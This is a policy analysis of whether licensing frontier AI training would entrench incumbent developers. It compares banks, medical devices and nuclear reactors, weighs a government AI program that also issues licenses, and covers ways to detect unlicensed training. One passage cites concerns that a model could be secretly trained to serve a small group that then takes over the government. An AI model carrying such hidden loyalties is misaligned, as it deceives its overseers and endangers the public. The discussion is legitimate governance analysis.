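Altman's exemption protects a startup only as long as it doesn't try to build a frontier model. It would spare a ten-person company that adapts somebody else's model for hospitals, but not Newco, or xAI in 2023, because a company that wants to rival the leaders has to cross any threshold that covers them. The two sides were therefore partly arguing about different newcomers, since supporters could truthfully promise that most startups would never need a license even if critics were right that the few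 serious challengers would.

S. 5616, a 2024 Senate bill, came closer to protecting new developers by including a non-binding statement that new requirements should not bar new entrants. Congress could give such a statement some force by forbidding the agency to consider how many developers already hold licenses and requiring it to publish separate average decision times for newcomers and incumbents.

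Every provision that spares newcomers, such as a wider exemption, also lets some models through without review. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* objected that licensing would be especially inadequate if it covered only efforts above a certain scale. A drafter therefore can't fully satisfy both this objection and Howard's.

### The argument since 2023

OpenAI's position has changed with the political climate. Fortune (2025) reported that when Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he warned against ill-considered rules that would slow down American AI. The Washington Post reported that he called a requirement for government approval before release "disastrous" for the US lead. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. By then the company had temporarily paused its largest planned training run.

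Rules can be mandatory without requiring a license, so the first question about OpenAI's proposal is whether a new developer would have to wait for permission. OpenAI could probably operate under the rules with or without a license requirement.

The White House was hostile to the call. By September 14, President Trump had rejected AI guardrails in general, saying that the only one needed was a strong, smart president, according to Axios. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of pursuing a regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company had supported SB 53, a California law that spares smaller companies. Its main duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

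An exemption based on revenue also covers well-funded companies with no sales, so it is better for a serious challenger than the exemption Altman described, but worse for safety. Anthropic's 2026 draft federal bill doesn't require a license and makes the government prove a danger in court. This suggests that the company's main aim isn't to keep rivals out, although the bill's other duties could still burden small firms more heavily.

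Established companies' motives for supporting or opposing a rule are weak evidence of whether it protects them from new ones. Industries that already require licenses provide better evidence, because researchers can count the companies that entered and measure how long they waited.

### Bank charters

Founders of a US bank need a charter from a state or from a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and nearly always need federal deposit insurance. Regulators examine the founders, their business plan and their capital before the bank has any customers. Of the three industries considered here, banking is the closest comparison to licensing an AI company with no track record.

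Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, studied why new banks almost disappeared after the 2008 financial crisis. More than 2,000 opened between 1990 and 2008, over 100 a year, but only seven opened from 2009 to 2013. Regulation seemed the obvious cause. In 2009, for instance, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) extended its period of close supervision for many new banks from three years to seven.

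Adams and Gramlich built a statistical model of how bank entry responds to economic conditions. They estimated that at least 75 percent of the fall in bank entry would have happened without any change in regulation, because very low interest rates and weak demand had made new banks a poor investment. That leaves at most a quarter for regulation and everything else the model omits.

The estimate is uncertain because the crisis brought low interest rates and stricter supervision at about the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate, and because rates had rarely been near zero in earlier decades. The model also fits later events poorly. The FDIC restored the three-year period in 2016 and interest rates eventually rose, yet fewer than 20 banks a year opened through 2024. Regulation may have mattered more than Adams and Gramlich found. Online banking may also have made a small new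 bank a permanently worse business.

Older research found a much larger effect. Stigler cited Sam Peltzman's estimate that federal control of bank entry, which Congress tightened in the 1930s, had cut the rate of new bank formation by about 60 percent. Under those rules, officials considered whether a community needed another bank, which limited the number of banks as well as screening them for safety. The gap between the two estimates is consistent with a "need" test keeping out more companies than a safety test does, but it doesn't measure the need test's effect, because the estimates come from different periods and methods.

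Regulators had some reason to be cautious about new banks. According to the FDIC, about one in eight banks that opened between 2000 and 2008 had failed by 2015, more than twice the failure rate of small established banks.

If an AI license took effect in 2028 and no new frontier developer appeared in 2029, the license might not be the cause, because investors could have lost interest in the same year. The banking comparison can't be used to estimate how much a license would affect the number of new AI developers. Adams and Gramlich had decades of data on thousands of small local banks, but only a small number of companies have seriously tried to build frontier models.

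### Medical devices

The FDA has to approve a high-risk medical device, such as a new kind of heart implant, before a company can sell it. In a 2017 paper, Ariel Stern, an economist then at Harvard Business School, compared review times for the first device of a given type with those for later devices of the same type.

Stern found that the first entrant with a type of medical device spent 34 percent longer in review than later ones, a difference of 7.2 months, which implies roughly 28 months against 21. Studies of drugs had found that early entrants got through review faster. Stern estimated that a delay of this length added at least 7 percent to the total cost of bringing such a device to market. The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference. Approval times fell substantially once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device, which suggests that the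 first applicant's review took longer because the agency was unsure what to ask for.

Letting somebody else go first doesn't necessarily help new companies. Stern's later entrants are later to a type of product, and many of them are large, established manufacturers. Small firms were less likely to go first, perhaps because they couldn't afford the extra wait. Another study, which Guha and colleagues cite, found that novel high-risk devices faced meaningful competition only from incumbents. Part of that may be due to patents and existing relationships with hospitals rather than the license. Stern's comparison covers only devices that the FDA approved, so it doesn't count the companies that gave up.

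The finding bears directly on how Congress treats incumbents in an AI law. If existing developers keep a permanent exemption, Newco might be the first company the agency reviews, and it would bear the burden of the agency's inexperience. If incumbents have to apply first, officials can resolve their questions while reviewing companies that still have revenue, then publish guidance that Newco can follow. A drafter who wants to help newcomers should therefore have incumbents apply early and require the agency to publish what it learned, with trade secrets removed.

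Guidance may go out of date sooner for AI than for medical devices. Heart implants change slowly, but an AI developer may change its training methods several times a year. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell warn that this kind of approval regulation would fit frontier AI badly if Congress applied it simplistically.

The FDA has begun to deal with a version of this problem in medical software. Guha and colleagues describe plans that let a manufacturer set out future updates in its original application instead of applying again for each one. The FDA approved 64 devices with AI in 2018 and 221 in 2023. An agency can evidently handle growing numbers of AI products, but these devices are narrow tools such as scan readers, and nobody has shown that an agency could review general-purpose models as quickly.

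### Nuclear reactors

Senator Lindsey Graham used nuclear reactors as his example when he asked Altman whether AI needed licenses, since nobody can build a nuclear plant without permission. At the time, Altman chaired Oklo, a reactor startup that had applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a license in March 2020. The commission denied the application in January 2022, saying Oklo hadn't supplied enough safety information. Oklo could apply again, and it survived to list its shares in 2024.

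NuScale, another newcomer, waited about six years for approval. It submitted its small reactor design at the end of 2016, and the commission certified it in January 2023. The company says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labor on the 12,000-page application. Ten months after the certification, NuScale and a group of Utah utilities canceled what would have been its first US plant because the expected price of the electricity had risen too far.

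The cancellation illustrates the main problem with blaming the commission for the shortage of new reactors, which is that reactors are extremely expensive to build and natural gas was for many years a cheaper source of power. Southern Company, an established utility, needed about four years to license two reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia, then more than a decade to finish them, at a total cost of over $30 billion. A faster license would have made little difference to that project.

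An AI developer, by contrast, could spend far longer in review than in construction. xAI says it built the first phase of its data center in 122 days, so a four-year review would have lasted twelve times as long. A delay that is only an inconvenience to companies in one industry may put those in another out of business, so the commission's record can't show how many AI companies a license would keep out. It does show what can happen when an agency judges an unfamiliar design against rules written for older ones and bills the applicant by the hour.

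Congress and the White House have recently tried to speed up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 led it to cut hourly fees for advanced reactor applicants by more than half. An executive order in May 2025 told it to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. That December, the commission's staff finished the safety review of a Wyoming reactor for TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, in about 18 months instead of the 27 first planned.

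These reforms suggest that much of the old delay was avoidable. But they came about half a century after Congress created the commission, and only once both parties wanted more nuclear power. A startup can't wait that long, so an AI statute would need deadlines from the start. It is also too early to know whether the faster reviews have missed anything. The FDA cut its median review time for standard drug applications from 2.8 years in 1986–1992 to 10.1 months in 2018, and Guha and colleagues cite research suggesting that it did so partly by relying on less evidence.

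### Fewer entrants

The simplest way a license can protect established companies is by reducing the number of new companies that enter. Officials may refuse some applicants, and others may never apply. The bank studies differ widely in their estimates of this effect. At the low end, it accounts for a quarter or less of a very steep fall in entry, and at the high end, it cuts the rate of entry by 60 percent.

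Too few companies will enter AI for anyone to estimate how licensing affects their number. If four well-funded companies would start without a license requirement and three would start with one, no statistical test could distinguish that difference from chance. The missing company could still matter a great deal if it was the one most likely to rival a government program or the leading private developer. Congress would learn more from the agency's records of refused and withdrawn applications, with reasons, than from a count of companies, although those records would omit founders who decided not to apply.

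### Slower entrants

A license can also protect incumbents by delaying newcomers, even if every qualified company eventually gets one. The waits below come from industries where products last for years. The last column shows what each wait would mean in AI if the compute needed to train a given model fell threefold each year, a rate close to the central estimate for language models.

| Decision | Time from filing | Compute a rival would then need to match the applicant's original plan |
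|---|---|---|
| Preliminary approval of Erebor, a national bank, 2025 | 4 months | 69% |
| Standard drug application, 2018 median | 10 months | 40% |
| High-risk device, later entrant | 21 months | 14% |
| Refusal of Oklo's reactor license, 2022 | 22 months | 13% |
| High-risk device, first entrant | 28 months | 7% |
| National charter for Varo, an online bank, 2020 | 3 years | 4% |
| NuScale's first reactor design, 2023 | 6 years | 0.1% |

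A newcomer that updated its plan while it waited for a license wouldn't fall as far behind, but it would still miss what it would have learned from training and selling a model in that time. An incumbent using its existing models during those months would keep learning.

Varo spent about three years and, by its own account, nearly $100 million on its bank charter. Erebor, whose founders include the defense entrepreneur Palmer Luckey, received preliminary approval from the same federal agency about four months after applying, under an administration that wanted more new banks. Final permission to open came later, so the comparison somewhat overstates Erebor's advantage. Even so, well-known founders with a great deal of money may get through a licensing process that stops ordinary ones. Such founders are also the most likely to start a frontier AI company. For them, the politics at the time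 could matter more than the statute, unless the statute leaves officials little discretion.

### Entrants that sell or partner

Many companies that find a license too slow or too expensive to get work through a partner that has one, or buy a company that does. Chime, a US financial app with millions of customers, has no bank charter and offers accounts through partner banks. LendingClub and SoFi, which began as online lenders, got their charters by buying small banks. All three gave customers new products that a count of new bank charters would miss. But a company that relies on a partner's license depends on the partner's terms and is unlikely to threaten the partner's main business.

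AI startups already sell to or join larger companies without a licensing requirement. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a startup that had raised more than $1 billion, and paid for the right to use its models. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that year, as did Google with Character.AI. The cost of chips and the difficulty of finding customers were probably enough to lead the startups to make these deals. If such deals became more common after a licensing requirement took effect, some of them would have happened anyway.

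A licensing requirement would give startups another reason to sell to an established company, because the buyer could offer a license to train as well as chips. A startup's investors might have to choose between waiting, say, nine months for a licensing decision and accepting an offer from a company that could start the training run the next week. If they sold, the startup's engineers would still build the model and the public might see no loss of innovation, but the country would have one fewer independent developer. For a startup that wanted to compete with established companies or a government program, having to sell would be close to being refused a license.

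The strength of the pressure on startups to sell to a license holder depends on whether the government licenses companies or individual training runs. If it licenses companies, the buyer's license would cover the startup's project as soon as the sale closed. If it licenses each run, the buyer has to get the same approval the startup would have needed, so selling saves the founders much less time. A statute that licenses companies could get a similar result by requiring a new review whenever a license holder takes over another developer's run above the threshold. It could also let a newcomer that partners with a license holder keep its own safety record, so that it can later apply alone without starting again.

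## Licensing when the government runs its own AI program

If the federal government built frontier models and also issued the licenses, it would decide which companies could compete with it. Officials might refuse a newcomer a license because its plans were unsafe or because they wanted to protect the government's own program from competition, and the newcomer might never learn the real reason. As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that a federal program builds frontier models, but the government has AI projects that could lead to such a program.

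### What the government builds now

The best-known federal AI program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes it as an Energy Department effort to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. The mission is building a platform that connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025).

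The mission relies on private companies for frontier models. POWER's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges* reports that, within a month of the order, the department signed non-binding agreements with 24 organizations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The platform lets researchers pick a frontier model and start work without waiting for procurement, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. Wilkinson's (2026) *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* reports that 11 companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October 2026, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI.

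The mission sponsors one general model for scientists, Genesis-Science-1. Arcee AI (2026), the startup leading the work, says it will secure the computing power and train the model, while government scientists supply data, set research tasks and check the results. The announcement gives no figure for training compute. Arcee's largest earlier model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active on any one token, and Arcee trained it on about 17 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token (C = 6ND), that training took about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Genesis-Science-1 would need roughly 75 times as much compute to reach 10^26, so it is very unlikely to be a frontier model.

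Bennet (2026), in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that the Energy Department plans to invite contributions to this work about every three months, and that organizations can offer their own open-weight models. For now, a small developer is more likely to work with the department than to compete with it.

Outsiders know much less about the classified work. Jamison (2026), in *The Genesis Mission*, reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, will focus on classified AI development and "advanced model capabilities". This could range from adapting a commercial model to training a new one. The government has the hardware to do either. El Capitan, the administration's supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has about 44,500 processors, each rated at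 nearly 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent of that speed, it would perform 10^26 operations in a little over two months. But El Capitan is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons, and training a frontier model also requires a team that knows how to do it.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October 2026, doesn't build models. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes it as a coordinating body rather than a research laboratory. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the group's first report, due around February 2027, will recommend what role the federal government should play in AI. Officials could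 use that report to propose a government AI program, although nothing public so far suggests they will.

The Super Intelligence Force has two aims that can conflict. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, says the government will promote AI and make it safe, as it "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Congress later decided that combining these aims in aviation had been a mistake, and it removed promotion from the Federal Aviation Administration's duties in 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people.

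S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, comes closest to providing for a government takeover. It would require the Energy Department's testing program to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if superintelligence seems likely to arise. The clause requires only proposals, which Congress could ignore, and gives nobody the power to seize a company.

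Under the bill, the Energy Department would propose options for nationalization while testing private developers' models and sponsoring one of its own. General federal law limits when officials can disclose trade secrets, but nothing in the bill stops the department's own AI staff from seeing the code, training data and parameters that developers hand over, so a developer could end up giving its most valuable secrets to a future competitor.

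The government can also acquire a stake in AI without building its own systems. The Los Angeles Times reports that Senator Sanders introduced a bill in June to create a sovereign wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. If the fund held shares in those companies, the government would profit whenever it denied a license to one of their competitors.

### The argument for closing entry

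Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the idea of a single national AI project widely known. In "The Project," chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that a government project to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people), will be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. He thinks startups can't protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should control something that might be as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps under contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing.

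*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites a formal recommendation for a "Manhattan Project for AGI" from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It warns that such a project would be hard to set up and secure.

To keep its AI project the only one, the government would still need something like a license even after a voluntary merger, because the merger wouldn't bind a company founded a year later. Aschenbrenner considers licensing the wrong kind of tool because he thinks ordinary regulation is far too weak for superintelligence.

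The best reason to stop a newcomer is to give the government's program time for safety work. A developer that is well ahead can pause for a few months to study an alarming test result, but one with a rival close behind may cut that work instead. The program's lead over its nearest rival, foreign or domestic, limits how long it can pause without falling behind.

| Nearest foreign rival | Domestic newcomer | Longest pause with the newcomer | Longest pause without it | Time gained by refusing a license |
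|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months behind | 4 months behind | 4 months | 9 months | 5 months |
| 5 months behind | 4 months behind | 4 months | 5 months | 1 month |
| 3 months behind | 4 months behind | 3 months | 3 months | None |

In the first case, five extra months could matter a great deal. In the last, refusing a license removes a domestic competitor but gains the government program no time, because the foreign competitor remains. Officials would often have to guess which case they were in, since foreign developers don't reliably publish their progress.

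Refusing licenses to newcomers also does little to reduce racing if the existing companies keep training frontier models independently. Five private labs would race each other about as much whether or not a sixth was licensed. The argument for refusal is therefore strongest when the existing companies have merged into the government program or stopped training frontier models, so that a newcomer would be the program's only domestic rival.

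The program could also lose staff to a newcomer. Aschenbrenner expects the program to need extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on researchers' freedom to leave, which many of them would dislike. Most federal employees can't earn much more than $200,000 a year in salary, a third of what Newco might pay. Twenty researchers who left together could take much of the program's practical knowledge with them. However, the government could respond more narrowly by hiring through contractors who pay market salaries and enforcing secrecy rules against people who take classified methods elsewhere.

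Another argument, which doesn't depend on speed, is that more attempts to build AGI mean more chances of disaster if each attempt could produce a system that nobody can control. If each project had an independent 2 percent chance of producing one, five projects would carry a combined risk of almost 10 percent. These figures are illustrative, and the outcomes wouldn't be independent because developers copy each other's methods and mistakes. A license that screened out careless developers would also reduce this risk without excluding careful ones.

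### The argument against closing entry

The research group Forethought compares a single project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Its best guess is that merging projects would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, but it stresses how uncertain this is.

Competing developers have the expertise to notice when a rival's safety claims are weak, and a motive to say so. If the government had the only frontier project, the people best able to judge its work would mostly be its own employees. Those who objected could resign, but they would have nowhere else to do similar work. Forethought worries especially about secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve a particular person or group without others knowing. This would be easier to hide with fewer independent experts, and a small group might use such a model to take over the government.

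Aschenbrenner argues that the country already trusts the government with nuclear weapons and relies on courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders to prevent abuse, rather than on private companies with their own arsenals. He also points out that AI labs' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. That criticism is fair, but an officer's refusal is a weaker check if AI systems can carry out the order instead, so the government's long record with nuclear weapons may be less reassuring than it looks.

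The public might also get worse access to AI. A single project has much less incentive to sell its best models soon and cheaply than companies competing for customers do. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only pretraining and safety testing, then give nearly state-of-the-art models to many companies to adapt and sell. Newcomers could then build businesses without training a frontier model. But they would depend on the project, and officials could end the arrangement much more easily than they could suppress a competitor.

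Forethought expects a single project to be more bureaucratic and probably less innovative, although pooling the country's chips could make it faster. Some people who replied to the analysis thought slower progress would be the main benefit of centralizing. Whether slower progress favors closing entry therefore depends on how dangerous the technology is and how close foreign rivals are. China might also respond by merging its own efforts, which would shrink the lead over China that closing entry was supposed to let the program use.

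The security argument for a single project is also uncertain. One project has fewer systems to defend and can draw on more government help, but it gives foreign spies a single, very valuable target. The Manhattan Project did most of its work at heavily guarded sites, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. The government could also require or provide strong security at several companies without closing any of them.

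The drawbacks of keeping out new private developers are greatest when the government would otherwise have the only frontier AI program, but that is also when keeping them out gains the most time. If several independent developers are already operating, excluding one newcomer means giving up fewer outside checks and does less to slow a race.

Officials might also refuse licenses to protect the government's program while citing safety as the reason. Suppose the program is a year late and Newco applies to train a similar model at a tenth of the cost. If officials approved the application, Congress might ask why the program needed its budget. That concern could lead them to find Newco's safety plan inadequate without anyone taking a bribe, and they might sincerely believe their finding. Ordinary ethics rules wouldn't help much, because they cover officials' personal interests, not their agency's.

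Licensing decisions attract suspicion even when the government isn't a competitor. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips to China. Nobody has proved the allegation, and a Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. If Commerce licensed frontier training while running its own frontier AI program, its refusals would raise similar questions about conflicts of interest.

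Forethought would rather improve whichever arrangement the country ends up with than push for a single project. If there are several projects, it suggests requiring developers to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. This is a form of licensing that keeps several developers in business. Forethought has since published *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of unfinished papers on a project shared between governments. Partner governments might watch each other more closely than a single government watches itself, but they would share an interest in keeping private rivals out.

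### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US government has been both a producer and a licensor before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the Manhattan Project's plants from the Army to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. Only the commission could own fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that sustain a nuclear chain reaction. It also owned every plant that could make significant quantities of it, apart from small research facilities. Because a power reactor produces plutonium as it runs, an electric utility couldn't own one.

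Private contractors did much of the work in the US government's nuclear program. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and Union Carbide ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. A government AI program could also use most of today's leading labs as contractors and still leave no room for an independent company.

Congress ended part of the monopoly after eight years, when it wanted a civilian nuclear industry and feared falling behind other countries. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms own and operate reactors with a license from the commission. The commission had to issue nonexclusive commercial licenses to applicants who met its conditions, but it could refuse for safety or national security reasons. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to reactor operators until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964.

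The commission now had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. It waived some fuel charges for private reactors and paid for research that helped them. In 1956, its safety advisers said they didn't have enough information to be sure that Fermi 1, a reactor proposed near Detroit, could operate without endangering the public. The commission approved construction anyway, and the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without harming the public.

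In that case, the double role made the commission too lenient toward private companies, since its mission was to get reactors built. If a government AI program's mission were to stay ahead of everyone else, it would have an incentive to be too strict with them. The precedent supports the general worry that an agency's other goals will affect its safety decisions, but it doesn't show that a licensor with its own program always refuses to license its rivals.

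A less famous decision is closer to the AI case. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's only uranium enrichment plants, told private companies to stop researching gas centrifuges, a different enrichment method. It feared that centrifuges would help other countries build nuclear weapons, a reasonable fear given that the technology later spread to Pakistan and beyond. But the decision also protected the commission's own plants from domestic competition, and an outside observer couldn't easily have separated the two motives.

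The Atomic Energy Commission first tried to resolve the conflict between developing and regulating reactors by separating the staff who did each in 1961, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both. Critics kept complaining, especially when some of the commission's own experts questioned its rules for emergency cooling in the early 1970s. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and a separate agency took over research, development and weapons.

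That second agency became part of the Energy Department in 1977. S. 2938 would therefore assign testing of private AI models to the successor of the commission's development side, which already has its own model to promote. The 1974 division also left most of the government's nuclear facilities outside the new regulator's control, so the Energy Department still supervises safety at many of its own sites.

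The nuclear monopoly worked because the government controlled fissile material. A company that defied the 1946 act had no fuel, and to make some it would have needed an enormous plant that officials would almost certainly have noticed. The government has no comparable control over AI chips. Private firms design them, a Taiwanese company manufactures most of the best ones, and a startup can rent thousands from a cloud provider. The government could try to gain control, but millions of chips are already in private hands, and it would first need to know where they were. Without that control, a licensing law would only make unlicensed training illegal, and a developer might break the law or avoid it by moving abroad.

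There was also no private nuclear industry to displace in 1946, because the government had built nearly everything and owned the secrets. In AI, private companies have built the frontier models, and researchers have published many of the methods. To get a monopoly, the government would have to take over or shut down businesses worth trillions of dollars, with millions of customers, and probably compensate their owners for any property it took.

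Nuclear technology was also easier to divide between public and private uses, because Congress could let utilities run reactors while reserving bombs for the government. Aschenbrenner expects AI to develop similarly, with private companies pursuing civilian uses once the most dangerous period has passed. But a model that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them for an attacker, so Congress can't as easily license the civilian version and reserve the military one for the government.

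### Safeguards against self-interested refusal

A licensing law can include safeguards that make it harder for officials to protect the government's own AI program from competition. Some of these safeguards would also prevent the government from excluding rivals on purpose, so Congress has to decide whether to allow that before choosing among them.

| Safeguard | What it mainly prevents | Could the government still exclude a safe rival? |
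|---|---|---|
| Separate licensing body | The program's managers deciding on their own competitors | Yes, if the statute allows refusals for reasons other than safety |
| Published criteria, limited to safety | Refusals for unstated reasons | No |
| Deadline with automatic approval | Refusal by delay | Yes, but only by refusing openly |
| Court review | Refusals that the statute doesn't allow | Yes, if the statute allows them |
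| Ban on considering the program's competitive position | Refusals meant to protect the program | No, unless officials disguise the reason |

A licensing body separate from the government's AI program needs its own budget and technical staff. Otherwise it will borrow experts from the program, which may employ many of the people who understand frontier training. It also needs a rule against sharing applicants' plans with the program. The cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence in the Sanders–Casar bill would be a regulator, as ExecutiveGov describes it. But if another part of the government ran a frontier program, both would still answer to the president.

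An independent commission would have somewhat more protection, though not complete protection. In June 2025, Trump removed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who said the president had given no cause. A drafter could therefore add safeguards that don't depend on the officials' independence, such as requiring the government's program to meet the same published safety standards as private developers. Officials would then have a reason not to set impossible standards, because the program's training runs would fail them too.

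Published licensing criteria prevent a monopoly only if they allow the government to refuse a license solely for specific safety and security failures, since a company can't do anything to meet a test such as "national need".

Whether Newco gets a deadline and court review depends on the statute's other provisions. A deadline like those for ordinary applications would stop officials from delaying Newco indefinitely, but they could still refuse on the last day. A judge could then examine the reason, but would probably have to accept it if Congress had authorized refusals to protect the program. Even under a vague statute, the constitutional guarantee of due process and the Administrative Procedure Act's ban on arbitrary decisions limit open-ended refusal, although courts tend to defer when officials cite national security. The program's managers would often have classified evidence, so the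 statute should let the judge see it and let a security-cleared lawyer for the applicant respond to it.

The ban on considering the program's competitive position is the hardest safeguard to write. Officials might refuse Newco a license on the grounds that its entry would force the program to rush its safety tests. That is a safety reason, but it exists only because Newco would compete with the program. If the ban covers this argument, officials can't act on the strongest case for keeping new developers out. Otherwise, they can use the argument against any competent rival, and it will sound more convincing against more competent ones.

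Licensing rules meant to keep the field open to new developers should bar officials from refusing a license because of how the applicant would affect the pace of the government's own AI work. Officials could still refuse an applicant that planned to use stolen methods or couldn't protect its model's parameters, because those reasons concern the applicant itself.

If Congress wants to exclude rivals, it would do better to say so in the statute, as it did in 1946, than to rely on officials to find fault with each application. The statute could ban new frontier training outside the program for two years, after which the ban would end unless Congress voted to renew it. Founders and investors would know in advance that they couldn't get a license, and the safety agency wouldn't have to invent reasons to reject them. Congress could partly make up for the lost outside scrutiny by giving independent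 experts access to the program's models and protecting employees who report problems. It would also have to apply the ban to incumbents, or the program would still face competition from the companies most able to catch up with it.

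## Detecting and punishing unlicensed training

An agency that licenses training runs has to find unlicensed runs early, because it can do much less once a developer has a finished model. A run of just over 10^26 operations takes about 129 days on 10,000 Nvidia B200 chips, but a company with 100,000 of them could finish in about 13 days. If the agency relied on quarterly reports, it might not learn of the faster run until the model was finished.

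Much of the research on detection concerns treaties, where one government has to check on another that may be lying. Baker, Kulp and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) looks for methods that would work even against a state determined to hide violations. A federal agency checking domestic developers has an easier job, since Congress can let it demand records, question people under oath and ask judges for warrants.

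| Source of evidence | What it reveals | What it misses | Who has to cooperate | Legal power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports | Planned and finished runs | Developers that lie or miscount | The developer | A duty to file, with penalties for false statements |
| Chip sales records | Who bought large numbers of chips | Resales, rentals and how buyers use the chips | Chip makers and distributors | A duty to keep and hand over records |
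| Cloud customer checks | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | Companies that own their chips | Cloud providers | A duty to identify customers and report large rentals |
| Power use | Large sites, and whether they are running | What the computers are working on | Utilities and site owners | Access to utilities' customer data |
| Inspections | Hardware, logs and saved models | Sites the agency doesn't know about | Site owners, unless a judge orders entry | A right of entry, usually with a warrant |
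| Employees | Hidden projects and false reports | Projects with a few loyal staff | Individual employees | Protection from retaliation, and perhaps rewards |

### Checking what developers report

Honest developers will report their own runs, and lying to a federal agency is already a federal crime. The agency can try to catch dishonest developers by comparing each report with the computing time the developer used.

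Suppose a developer reports a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations, but its records show 69 million hours of H100 use. At 40 percent of the chips' rated speed, that is enough for 10^26 operations. The developer might say the rest went to failed experiments or to serving customers, and the agency could then ask for the logs. The comparison can't prove a violation by itself, because efficiency varies. At 30 percent of rated speed, the same hours yield 7.5 × 10^25 operations, and at 50 percent they yield 1.25 × 10^26.

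*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that data center operators keep a registry of training transcripts, including saved copies of the parameters and everything needed to repeat the run. It estimates that this would be feasible in less than a year. But the registry would contain nearly all of a developer's secrets, and several of the big cloud providers build their own models. A start-up should be able to keep its own transcripts, in a form it can't alter later, and show them to the agency when asked.

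### Chip sales and cloud customers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors as a first step. These records identify the first buyer, but chips can change hands.

Tracing chips can be slow even when the law restricts who may have them. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling, before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to Lau and colleagues. Commerce did not put the company on its list of restricted foreign buyers until November 23, 2026. Nvidia has since announced that some overseas cloud providers will have to verify where its chips are. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes proposals to build identifiers into chips and record them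 in an international registry, though this might mean replacing or modifying chips already in use.

S. 5616, the 2024 Senate bill, would require chip sellers and cloud providers to follow know-your-customer standards, similar to the rules that make banks verify their clients' identities. They would have to record each customer's name, internet address, owners and intended place of use, and report transactions that could threaten national security.

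These checks apply only to dealings with foreign persons. Newco, the hypothetical start-up with $2 billion, is an American company, so its cloud provider wouldn't have to check it. The bill also treats anyone located in the United States as a US person. Commerce's interim rule of November 16, 2026 is likewise aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through overseas data centers. Rules like these help enforce export controls but would do little to enforce a domestic license.

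S. 5616 would also require data center owners to report the location and owner of each large site, but not to name their tenants or describe the work done there. The bill's cutoff of 10^20 operations a second equals about 100,000 H100s or 44,000 B200s in 16-bit arithmetic, so a building with only the 10,000 chips that Newco needs would fall well below it. The bill doesn't specify which kind of arithmetic to use, and chips are faster at lower precision, so owners could reasonably disagree about whether a site is covered.

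Enforcing a domestic license requires a check before the training run starts. Congress could bar cloud providers from supplying more than a set amount of computing power for training unless the customer shows a license or signs a statement that its run doesn't need one. The provider would then have its own legal reason to be careful. The agency would have to publish a list of current licenses so providers could confirm them quickly.

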